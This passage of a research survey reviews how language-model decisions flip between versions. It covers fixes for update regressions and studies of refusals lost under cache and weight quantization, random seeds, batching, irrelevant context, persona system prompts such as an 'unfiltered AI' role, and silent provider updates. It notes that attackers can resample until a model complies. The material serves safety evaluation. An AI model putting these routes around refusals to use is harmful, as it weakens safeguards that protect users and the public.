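Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy. But in that test, the new network's training offered nothing beyond what the old network had already learned. When the new network was also larger and had more training data, normal training cut the error rate from 35.3% to 23.8%, with negative flips on 3.6% of images. One form of focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate to 2.3%, but its error rate was 28.6%, so users would have seen fewer new mistakes but more mistakes in total.

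Ensembles avoid this drawback, but running 16 networks takes about 16 times the computation of running one. A developer also can't apply the method fully to a single model that is already in use, because both the old and the new system have to be ensembles.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the copying approach to language models in *MUSCLE*. They studied what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model for a task, then repeats the fine-tuning on a newer base model. On a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong.

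Their remedy gives the new model an extra round of training, which pulls it towards the old model's probabilities when it predicts the wrong next token and towards those of the normally updated model when it predicts the right one. This cut negative flips on the same test to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Much of the drop in flips came from the model making fewer errors. By Yan and colleagues' relative measure, negative flips fell from 52% to 41% of what unrelated errors would produce, a reduction of about a fifth.

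The method works poorly when the old model solves few problems correctly. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30.0%. The extra training lowered the successor's score to 27.0% and barely reduced negative flips, from 2.01% to 1.97%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that copying an old model could transfer its biases, but they didn't test this.

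### Averaging the old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, took a simpler approach. They fine-tuned the old model on the enlarged dataset and then averaged the weights of the two versions:

$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

A larger $a$ keeps the result closer to the old model. A developer can adjust $a$ after training, for instance in response to complaints about an update, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run. Averaging works only if the new model's training starts from the old model. A model trained separately on the same data can have such different weights that averaging them with the old model's produces a model that performs badly.

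Tests of the method used classifiers for voice-assistant requests, banking questions and news articles. Some updates added examples of existing categories, and others added new categories. Each entry gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate.

| Update | Ordinary retraining | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| More examples, voice assistant | 83.4% / 3.3% | 83.4% / 1.4% |
| More examples, banking | 86.2% / 3.0% | 85.5% / 0.8% |
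| More examples, news | 88.0% / 3.4% | 88.0% / 1.5% |
| New categories, voice assistant | 83.9% / 3.2% | 83.2% / 1.4% |
| New categories, banking | 86.5% / 2.8% | 86.0% / 1.0% |
| New categories, news | 87.9% / 3.5% | 87.6% / 3.6% |

Some of the benefit comes from starting the new model's training from the old model. In the banking test with more examples, that step alone reduced negative flips from 3.0% to 1.6%. Averaging the weights is less reliable when the new model must learn new categories, and it didn't help with the news articles. The old model wasn't trained on the new categories, so accuracy on them falls rapidly to zero once the old model's weights dominate the average.

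### Keeping both models

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, argue that making a single model copy its predecessor always trades consistency against new learning. They propose training the new model without this constraint and keeping the old one alongside it. In one version, the system uses the new model's answer only when the new model is more confident than the old one. Any negative flip this causes would also have happened with a full switch to the new model.

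Calibration is useful here because it makes the two models' confidence comparable. Adam and colleagues prove that if both models and the combined system are perfectly calibrated, the combination is at least as accurate as the new model, though it may not capture everything the new model has learned. In the hospital example, A and B are always 70% confident in their decisions, so every comparison is a tie and the system always keeps the old model's answer, which avoids flips but makes no use of the second trait.

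These remedies date from 2020 to 2024, and the experiments used models much weaker than current ones. None of the results above concerns refusals. In 2026, Sheng and Lu found that no universal signal predicts which questions a new language model will get wrong that its predecessor got right, which suggests that flips between releases will remain hard to anticipate.

To apply these methods to refusals, the developer would also have to decide which of the old model's decisions to keep. Ordinary distillation would preserve its refusals of dangerous requests, but also its refusals of harmless requests and any answers it gave to dangerous ones. Focal distillation favours the decisions that were right, so it needs a label for each training request showing whether the model should refuse. Averaging the weights needs no labels, but it can't keep only the right decisions.

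## Refusals lost and gained when a model is compressed

Quantization is convenient for studying lost refusals, because anyone with an open model can run the original and compressed versions on the same harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 found heavy losses in some models and almost none in others. The losses didn't show up in several of the averages a developer might have checked, because new refusals offset them, unaffected models diluted them, or the average didn't measure refusal.

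### Counting lost refusals

Xu and colleagues measure losses with *ConditionalFlip*, the share of the baseline's refusals that become compliance:

$$\text{ConditionalFlip} = \frac{\text{requests that the baseline refuses and the changed version answers}}{\text{requests that the baseline refuses}}.$$

The measure ignores new refusals, so a version that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%.

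Xu and colleagues tested eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They rounded only the key-value cache and left the weights unchanged. Their five test sets contain 1,894 prompts, but 541 test whether a model follows instructions and 250 are safe requests. AdvBench, the main set of harmful requests, has 520. The WildGuard model labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance. On a sample of 200 replies, its labels matched the final human labels 94% of the time.

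The table shows each model at the highest cache precision (8, 4, 3 or 2 bits) where it lost more than 10% of its refusals on AdvBench.

| Model | Cache | Perplexity | Refusal rate | ConditionalFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | 3.7 → 4.1 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |
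| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | 5.3 → 6.7 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | 5.5 → 27 | 96.9% → 55.8% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 6.9 → 62 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | 10.0 → 100 | 98.1% → 49.2% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 6.4 → 1,634 | 93.1% → 40.6% | 58.1% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2 bits | 4.6 → 18,068 | 94.8% → 12.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 7.7 → 2,589 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
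| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 bits | 3.7 → 9,941 | 98.8% → 1.5% | 98.4% |

Only a few of these models fit Xu and colleagues' description of the collapse as silent, meaning that perplexity doesn't reveal it. Perplexity rose by 3% in Mistral-7B, 10% in Mixtral and about a quarter in Yi-1.5-9B, but roughly fivefold or more in the other eight. An operator who checked perplexity in those eight would have known that something was badly wrong.

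The refusal rate also hid the losses in Mistral-7B and Mixtral, because new refusals offset most or all of them. Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 requests with the full-precision cache and 322 with the 4-bit cache. It lost 50 refusals and gained about 44, so 18% of its decisions flipped while the refusal rate moved by 1.2 points. Mixtral lost about 40 and gained about 40. In other runs, its ConditionalFlip was between 10.2% and 12.5%. Both models had complied with more than a quarter of the requests before compression, whereas the other nine had refused over 90% and had few new refusals to gain.

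A model can refuse more harmful requests overall after compression and still comply with some that it refused before. On HarmBench, another set of 320 harmful requests, LLaMA-3.1 refused 65.3% at full precision and 76.6% with a 3-bit cache, but the compressed version complied with 12% of the requests refused at full precision.

Some of a compressed model's new refusals may just be broken text. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys in LLaMA's cache to 3 bits, the model lost 18 refusals on AdvBench, but it lost only 8 when they rounded the values as well. On 16 prompts, the version with only the keys rounded complied and the other did not. WildGuard had graded the other version's replies to those prompts as refusals, but they were much less coherent and averaged 76 characters instead of 1,137.

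### Precision limits and production software

Qwen-2.5-7B was the first model to fail as precision was reduced. At full precision it refused 18 of 19 direct requests for help with things like weapons and malware. It lost 5 of those refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma-2 still kept over 99% of its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits, so a precision that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. Size helped within the Qwen family, where the 72-billion-parameter model lost only 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits.

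These experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with vLLM's own 8-bit floating-point caches. Of 99 refusals on 100 AdvBench requests, the model lost 7 with the more precise format and 30 with the less precise one. It had lost only 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the damage. With so few requests, the true losses could be about 4% to 14% and 22% to 40%, and this was the most fragile model in the study. Almost no new refusals offset the lost ones, so the refusal rate fell from 99% to 93% and 69%, and a direct test of refusals would have caught the problem.

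In a speculative decoding setup, where Qwen-2.5-7B checked tokens drafted by a smaller model, a 3-bit cache cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from 87.5% to zero. Monitoring speed would not have revealed this change, because the system still produced 24.2 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 before.

Most of the prompts in the study were single messages. In conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals after 4-bit rounding, while Mistral-7B lost none.

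### Refusing safe requests and accepting harmful ones

XSTest, another of the test sets, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones (typically something like "how do I kill a process on my computer?") and 200 unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B went from refusing 2.0% of the safe prompts to refusing 85.2%. It also complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts that it had refused before. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, rather than becoming more or less cautious. That is plausible, though at 2 bits some of the apparent refusals are probably garbled text.

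Pooling the safe and unsafe prompts would hide much of this, because new refusals of safe prompts would offset lost refusals of unsafe ones. Phi-3.5-mini originally refused 18 of the safe prompts and 184 of the unsafe ones. With a 3-bit cache, it refused 131 safe prompts and stopped refusing 84 of those 184 unsafe ones. Its refusal rate over all 450 prompts would have risen only from 45% to somewhere between 51% and 55%.

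### Why refusals might be fragile

Earlier research found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. A direction is a weighted sum of those numbers. Perplexity depends on the activations as a whole, so an error along a few directions could change whether the model refuses without changing perplexity much.

Xu and colleagues trace the error to a shared rounding grid. Each key in the cache is a list of numbers called channels, and a simple quantizer uses the same grid for all of them. Suppose the widest channel spans 30 units. A 4-bit grid divides that span into 15 steps of 2 units each. A channel that only varies between −0.5 and 0.5 then rounds to the same value every time, which erases any information it carried. With its own grid, that channel would have steps of about 0.07 units. Separate grids should therefore restore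 refusals that depend on narrow channels, but do little for those that depend on the widest ones, whose steps would stay about the same size.

Their diagnostic, *Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR), tests this at the layer where rounding costs the most refusals:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of refusals lost with a grid for each channel}}{\text{share of refusals lost with one shared grid}}.$$

Separate grids reduced the loss from 5.4% to zero for Gemma-2 (a PCR of 100%) and from 68.8% to 31.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B (a PCR of about 55%).

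The best evidence for this account comes from rounding small parts of a model. Rounding only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache to 3 bits removed 427 of its 515 AdvBench refusals. Within that layer, rounding a random tenth of the channels removed 3 refusals, while rounding everything except the most active 5% removed 387. In Mistral-7B, no single layer accounted for more than 22% of refusals. Rounding also disturbed the refusal direction 8.2 times as much in Qwen as in Mistral, but Qwen's total rounding error was about 4.5 times as large, which explains much of that difference.

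Xu and colleagues also say that the directions behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the activations as a whole, but they didn't measure this. They show that it would follow if those directions carried 100 to 1,000 times less energy than average, a range they chose because it would fit the gap between perplexity and refusals.

### Finding and repairing the damage

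The diagnostic procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. The developer rounds one layer at a time to find where refusals are most sensitive, counts how many layers matter, computes PCR at the worst one, and then chooses a repair. One repair stores the most sensitive layers' cache at 16 bits. Another gives each group of 64 channels its own grid, and neither requires retraining.

Keeping two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B's 4-bit cache at 16 bits cut ConditionalFlip from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. At 2 bits, grouped grids cut Gemma-2's ConditionalFlip from 91.8% to 2.7% and used about 3% more. Mistral-7B improved only from 15.2% to 7.3%, and Phi-3.5-mini needed 47% more cache memory to get from 43.8% to 6.9%. ConditionalFlip doesn't measure whether the repaired models refused safe requests.

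The repairs clearly work, but the evidence for using PCR to choose between them is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that PCR identified the right kind of repair for all nine of their main models and for one from a family they had not used before. But no model had a PCR below 30%, so they never tested the case where separate grids should be useless. PCR is also a poor predictor of how much a repair will help. With a more sophisticated quantizer at 2 bits, DeepSeek-7B (PCR 88%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (PCR 55%) both recovered only about 22% of what they had lost.

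### Good answers from models that stop refusing

Kadadekar's cases of steady quality and lost refusals come from quantized weights, not a quantized cache, in six open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar tested a range of GGUF formats, which people use to run models on their own computers, and two 4-bit methods called AWQ and GPTQ. A combination of model and format counts as *hidden-danger* if its quality score falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine of the 51 combinations qualified (changes in percentage points):

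| Model | Format | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

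A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. Seven of the nine use AWQ or GPTQ, though only 11 combinations in the study use either method. By contrast, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals under these methods, so a quality check would have caught the problem.

This example shows a metric that failed to capture the refusal decision, rather than lost and gained refusals cancelling out. Kadadekar reports net changes in the refusal rate, not how many decisions flipped on the same prompts, so the small changes are hard to interpret. One 5-bit format changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any model, but it could still have flipped many more decisions than that figure suggests.

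Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across each model's formats. All 36 pairings correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. For instance, versions with better quality scores refused more often in three models and less often in the other three. This is a good reason not to infer safety from quality, but it isn't much evidence that the relationship really reverses between models. Each correlation rests on a handful of formats, and if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time.

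Kadadekar also tried four internal probes on 17 model versions, but none reliably identified the dangerous ones. In every compressed version, the refusal direction kept a similarity above 0.97 to the original (1 would be identical), even where most refusals had been lost, so an intact direction doesn't show that a model is safe. Xu and colleagues' account could still be right, because rounding could push activations along a direction that itself stays the same. Neurons that respond to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in safe versions as well as dangerous ones.

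A score based on the wording of refusals did better. When a version lost refusals, its remaining ones tended to be longer and more varied in wording. The score flagged all ten risky combinations for further testing and rated 23 of 45 as low-risk. But Kadadekar fitted it to the same data, and computing it requires generating replies to harmful requests, which could be graded directly instead.

The safety tests used single-turn prompts, and no human checked the grades. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies, and its labels matched the original grader's on 90% of them. None of the ten risky combinations changed category under the new labels.

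### Opposite changes in different models

The clearest example of cancellation across models is the one from *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, in which the pooled refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose by only half a point at 4 bits. Of the eight models behind that figure, which have 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, four had changed by more than chance would explain:

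| Model | Change in refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.2 points |
| SmolLM2-360M | −7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2 points |

The two Qwen models moved in opposite directions even though they are from the same family and were quantized the same way. These numbers depend entirely on WildGuard's grading. Only eight of the XSTest replies it graded had human labels, and it agreed with seven of them. Kaya also found opposite shifts on harmful requests. One small model continued harmful replies more often after 4-bit quantization, and another complied with fewer jailbreaks.

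On the 520 AdvBench requests, pooling the models diluted a large drop in one of them instead. The average refusal rate across the eight models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits, but SmolLM2-1.7B's fell by 18.5. Two models hardly changed, and TinyLlama refused only 1.2% of the requests before compression, so its rate could not fall much.

Flips in opposite directions also partly cancelled out within individual models. Gemma-3-1B's refusal rate fell by 6.2 points, but 17.7% of its decisions flipped, about 12% from refusal to compliance and 6% the other way. Small models often reply with something useless, so not every lost refusal produced a harmful answer. After correcting the automatic grades with a sample of human labels, the study estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points across the eight models, a little over half of the measured fall in refusals.

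## Flips without any change to the model's weights

Compression changes some decisions because it alters the numbers a model computes with, but decisions also flip when the weights stay the same. The cause can be the random numbers used to pick each token, the other requests a server is handling at the time, or text in the prompt that is unrelated to the request.

### Random seeds and temperature

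When a model writes a reply, the *seed* fixes the random numbers it uses to choose tokens. The *temperature* controls how random those choices are, from no randomness at 0 to ordinary sampling from the model's probabilities at 1.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counts a request as flipped for a model if that model's 20 replies did not all get the same label. 18.4% of requests flipped for Gemma 3 12B, and 26–28% flipped for each of the other three models, one Llama and two Qwen models.

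Those figures are much higher than the chance that two runs disagree. Suppose a model refuses every request 99% of the time, independently on each attempt. Two attempts at the same request disagree about 2% of the time, but the chance that 20 attempts don't all agree is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} - 0.01^{20} \approx 18\%,$$

which is roughly Gemma's figure. With 100 attempts it would be 63%, although the model would be no less stable.

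Larsen's stability scores imply that two randomly chosen settings disagree on about 5–11% of requests. By comparison, 24.9% of requests flip at least once across 20 settings. Across the four models, an average of 94.6% of a request's labels matched its most common label. Two settings can disagree only if at least one of them produced a less common label, so on average they disagree on at most 2 × 5.4%, or 10.8%, of requests. They disagree on at least 5.4% because, whichever label one setting produces, no more than 94.6% of settings share it on average.

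The pairwise rate is the right comparison for flip rates from compression or updates. The higher figure is more relevant to attackers, who can keep trying until the model complies. Larsen saw full compliance at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. For half of those 454, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average. The 454 total includes any requests that the model always answers, so instability accounts for only part of it.

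Many of the flips were also fairly mild. The share of requests that flip at least once falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of them, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Raising the temperature made decisions less stable without making the average look worse. On average, 7.8% of requests flipped at least once across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. The share of replies that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature replies were too incoherent to help anyone. A developer who looked only at the compliance rate might conclude that the higher temperature was safer.

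The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, because the model makes no random choices. Grading errors explain some of the flips at that setting, but the replies also varied. All five replies were identical for 73.4% of requests to the Llama model but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding when a GPU processes several requests at once.

### Batching

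Servers usually process requests in groups, called *batches*, to save time. The size of a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and the order can change the sum because computers round as they go. For example, a machine that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Such rounding differences slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model can pick a different one, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

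Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested how often batching changes whether a model refuses a prompt. The protocol runs the same prompt alone and in batches of up to 32, always at temperature 0. It also includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to test whether safety decisions are more likely to change than other answers.

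In the first study, which tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, decisions seemed to flip more often on safety prompts than on ordinary questions. Labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary questions. But when one reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips, only 17 were real. In most of the others, the model had reworded its reply and the automatic scorer had mislabeled it. After correction, the estimated flip rate on safety prompts was about 0.16%, or one in 600, so grading errors may account for most of the apparent gap.

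The pattern also failed to hold across 15 models, where safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as the others. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of alignment training had no detectable effect on it. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all (correlation 0.91). In total, 159 decisions changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. These labels came from an automatic scorer too, so the true rates may be lower.

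In a separate study, Kadadekar varied the other requests in the batch and found no effect on the overall refusal rate, but the test could detect only shifts of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards the unsafe answer, which is unlikely to be chance. But 31 flips is a small sample, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had actually run together in only 22.1% of cases. The flips are therefore weak evidence of a danger that the average missed, though the average was measured too imprecisely to be strong evidence that there is no danger.

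Kadadekar's clearest result is that batch-dependent arithmetic was evidently responsible for the flips on the hardware and software tested. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped in the first study and ran them again in vLLM, the serving program. With standard settings, 22 of the labels flipped, but no label or reply changed with a setting that makes calculations independent of batch size. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching flips decisions.

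### Irrelevant text in the prompt

AI agents often work with long documents, search results and logs that are mostly irrelevant to the decision they have to make. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers, measuring correctness rather than refusals. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question, using ten versions of the text. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each version, all at temperature 1.

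Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's accuracy on question $i$ when the text is added, averaged over the ten versions. *Instability* is the average size of this change over $N$ questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

*Worst-tail Degradation* is the average loss among the $m$ questions that suffered most, where $m$ is 10% of the total:

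$$\text{Worst-tail Degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } m} \Delta_i.$$

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text cuts accuracy on one from 90% to 40%, raises it on another from 40% to 90%, and doesn't affect the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same, but Instability is 10 points and Worst-tail Degradation is 50 points.

Instability gives the lowest rate of flips between right and wrong that any pairing of random answers could produce, just as the average of $|p_1 - p_2|$ does for flips between refusing and complying. The actual flip rate can be higher.

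The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each entry shows the change in average accuracy, then Instability, then Worst-tail Degradation, in percentage points. Chance alone pushes the last two above zero, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of that effect.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
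| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, average accuracy moved by less than one point in five of the eight models, but in those five, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 to 21 points. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88% of the total movement, so most questions barely changed.

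A high Instability score doesn't always mean that gains and losses cancelled. The highest in the study was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a science test called GPQA, but average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so much of the movement was in one direction. Low scores can also mislead, because a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1 had an Instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 3.8% of the questions right.

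The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged zero, so a developer can't use one model to find another's fragile questions. Within GPT-5.4, the same questions tended to be affected when Zhang and colleagues replaced the made-up words with random tokens, web pages, or earlier questions and answers, but the correlation was only 0.37.

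A model's uncertainty about a question gives some warning that its accuracy will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's accuracy on the question without added text. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21, and its correlation with the direction of the change was close to zero. (The 0.21 comes from using separate samples to measure uncertainty and change. Using the same samples for both gives a much higher figure, because sampling luck affects both.)

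When a model is uncertain, it is nearly tied between answers, so its decision flips easily. But meaningless text carries no information about the right answer and could push the model either way. The uncertainty measure doesn't show the direction either, since $s(1-s)$ is 0.24 whether the model is right 40% or 60% of the time. An evaluator can therefore use uncertainty to choose which questions to test more often, but not to predict which ones the model will get worse at.

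The figures in the table come from models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Reasoning first helped a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its Instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Higher reasoning effort also helped GPT-5.4, but the benefit levelled off and some questions still got much worse. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT models in the table, and its current ones may be steadier, but better benchmark scores don't guarantee steadier answers. Google's instruction-tuned version of a Gemma 4 model was 20 points more accurate than the base version on a similar test, yet its Worst-tail Degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

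### Assigned traits

Companies that build on a language model often give it a role or personality through a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) tested how this affects refusals by comparing a model's decisions under each of 15 traits with its decisions when it had none. The traits included adversarial roles such as an "unfiltered AI", harmless roles such as a helpful pediatrician, and personality traits such as bluntness.

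Two measures separate changes in the average from changes on individual requests. Let $R_\tau$ be the refusal rate under trait $\tau$ and $R_0$ the rate with no trait. Let $r_\tau(x)$ and $r_0(x)$ be the corresponding decisions on request $x$. For $T$ traits and $n$ requests,

$$\text{Trait-Induced Deviation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau} |R_\tau - R_0|,$$

$$\text{Trait-Induced Flip Rate} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[r_\tau(x) \neq r_0(x)].$$

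The deviation is the average size of the shift, and the flip rate is always at least as large as the deviation. The table gives both for three small open models, on four sets of harmful requests and four sets of benign ones.

| Model | Harmful requests: deviation | Harmful requests: flip rate | Benign requests: deviation | Benign requests: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
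| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 12.7% | 18.1% | 11.8% | 20.3% |

The difference between the two columns shows how many flips cancelled out. On harmful requests, a typical trait flipped 12.4% of the Llama model's decisions but moved its refusal rate by only 6.4 points, so about 9.4% of decisions flipped in the trait's prevailing direction on that test set and 3.0% flipped against it. The change in refusal rate would have alerted a developer to a problem but understated the number of flips by about half.

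Traits seem to push many requests the same way, which may be why the changes cancel only partly. Cao measured how each trait shifted the models' internal activations on harmful requests. Most of the shifts were towards activations typical of benign requests, and four directions accounted for 77–79% of the variation between traits. Training the Llama model to ignore those four directions cut its flip rate on harmful requests from 12.4% to 5.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 14.0% to 15.5%.

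### Emotional appeals and the wording of questions

Some changes to a prompt leave decisions stable. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether hard-luck stories sway models that must apply fixed rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, below the required 680. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and the other adds a neutral passage of about the same length. The right decision in both is to deny the loan. They tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, on nine such cases in lending, medical triage and grade appeals.

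Chun and Elkins found that the emotional story changed the average approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. They also compared each emotional reply with its neutral counterpart, and 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%) disagreed. Of these flips, 45% favoured the applicant and the rest went against them. The nearly unchanged average therefore hid a small number of flips.

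They attribute those flips to random sampling, which is plausible because the models ran at temperature 0.7. Comparing neutral replies with each other would show whether the same 2.9% appears without an emotional story.

The clarity of the cases probably also kept the flip rate low. For example, a score of 672 is clearly below a threshold of 680. In a less clear case, where the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include no effect. The models were not generally hard to sway, since adding a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules raised the approval rate from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted it.

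The wording of a question can affect a model's answer far more than an emotional story does. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models facing moral dilemmas either whether they approved of a course of action or whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. With thinking turned off and "yes" printed as the first option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Averaging the two wordings would put its support near 50% and make it look undecided, although it was answering "no" to almost every question. Some of the planned answers for this model were missing, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect. Huang's breakdown implies that printing "no" first would reduce the gap to 49 points, so the order of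 the options also had a large effect.

### Models behind a fixed name

People who use a model through a provider's service usually can't tell whether its weights have changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two problems. In substitution, the provider serves a different model from the one it names. In drift, the provider considers the model unchanged, but something about how it runs has changed since the evaluation. Tests for substitution often pool many replies to average out a model's ordinary variation. This works well for telling two models apart but less well for detecting drift within one.

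According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but OpenAI can point that name to a new version without notice, so the weights may well have changed.

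Other model names include a date, and the model behind them is supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to study AI agents that adapt to an evaluator. Its measure of coupling averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same protocol in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a technical fault could also produce eight exact zeros, for example if the format of the replies changed and the testing software failed to handle it.

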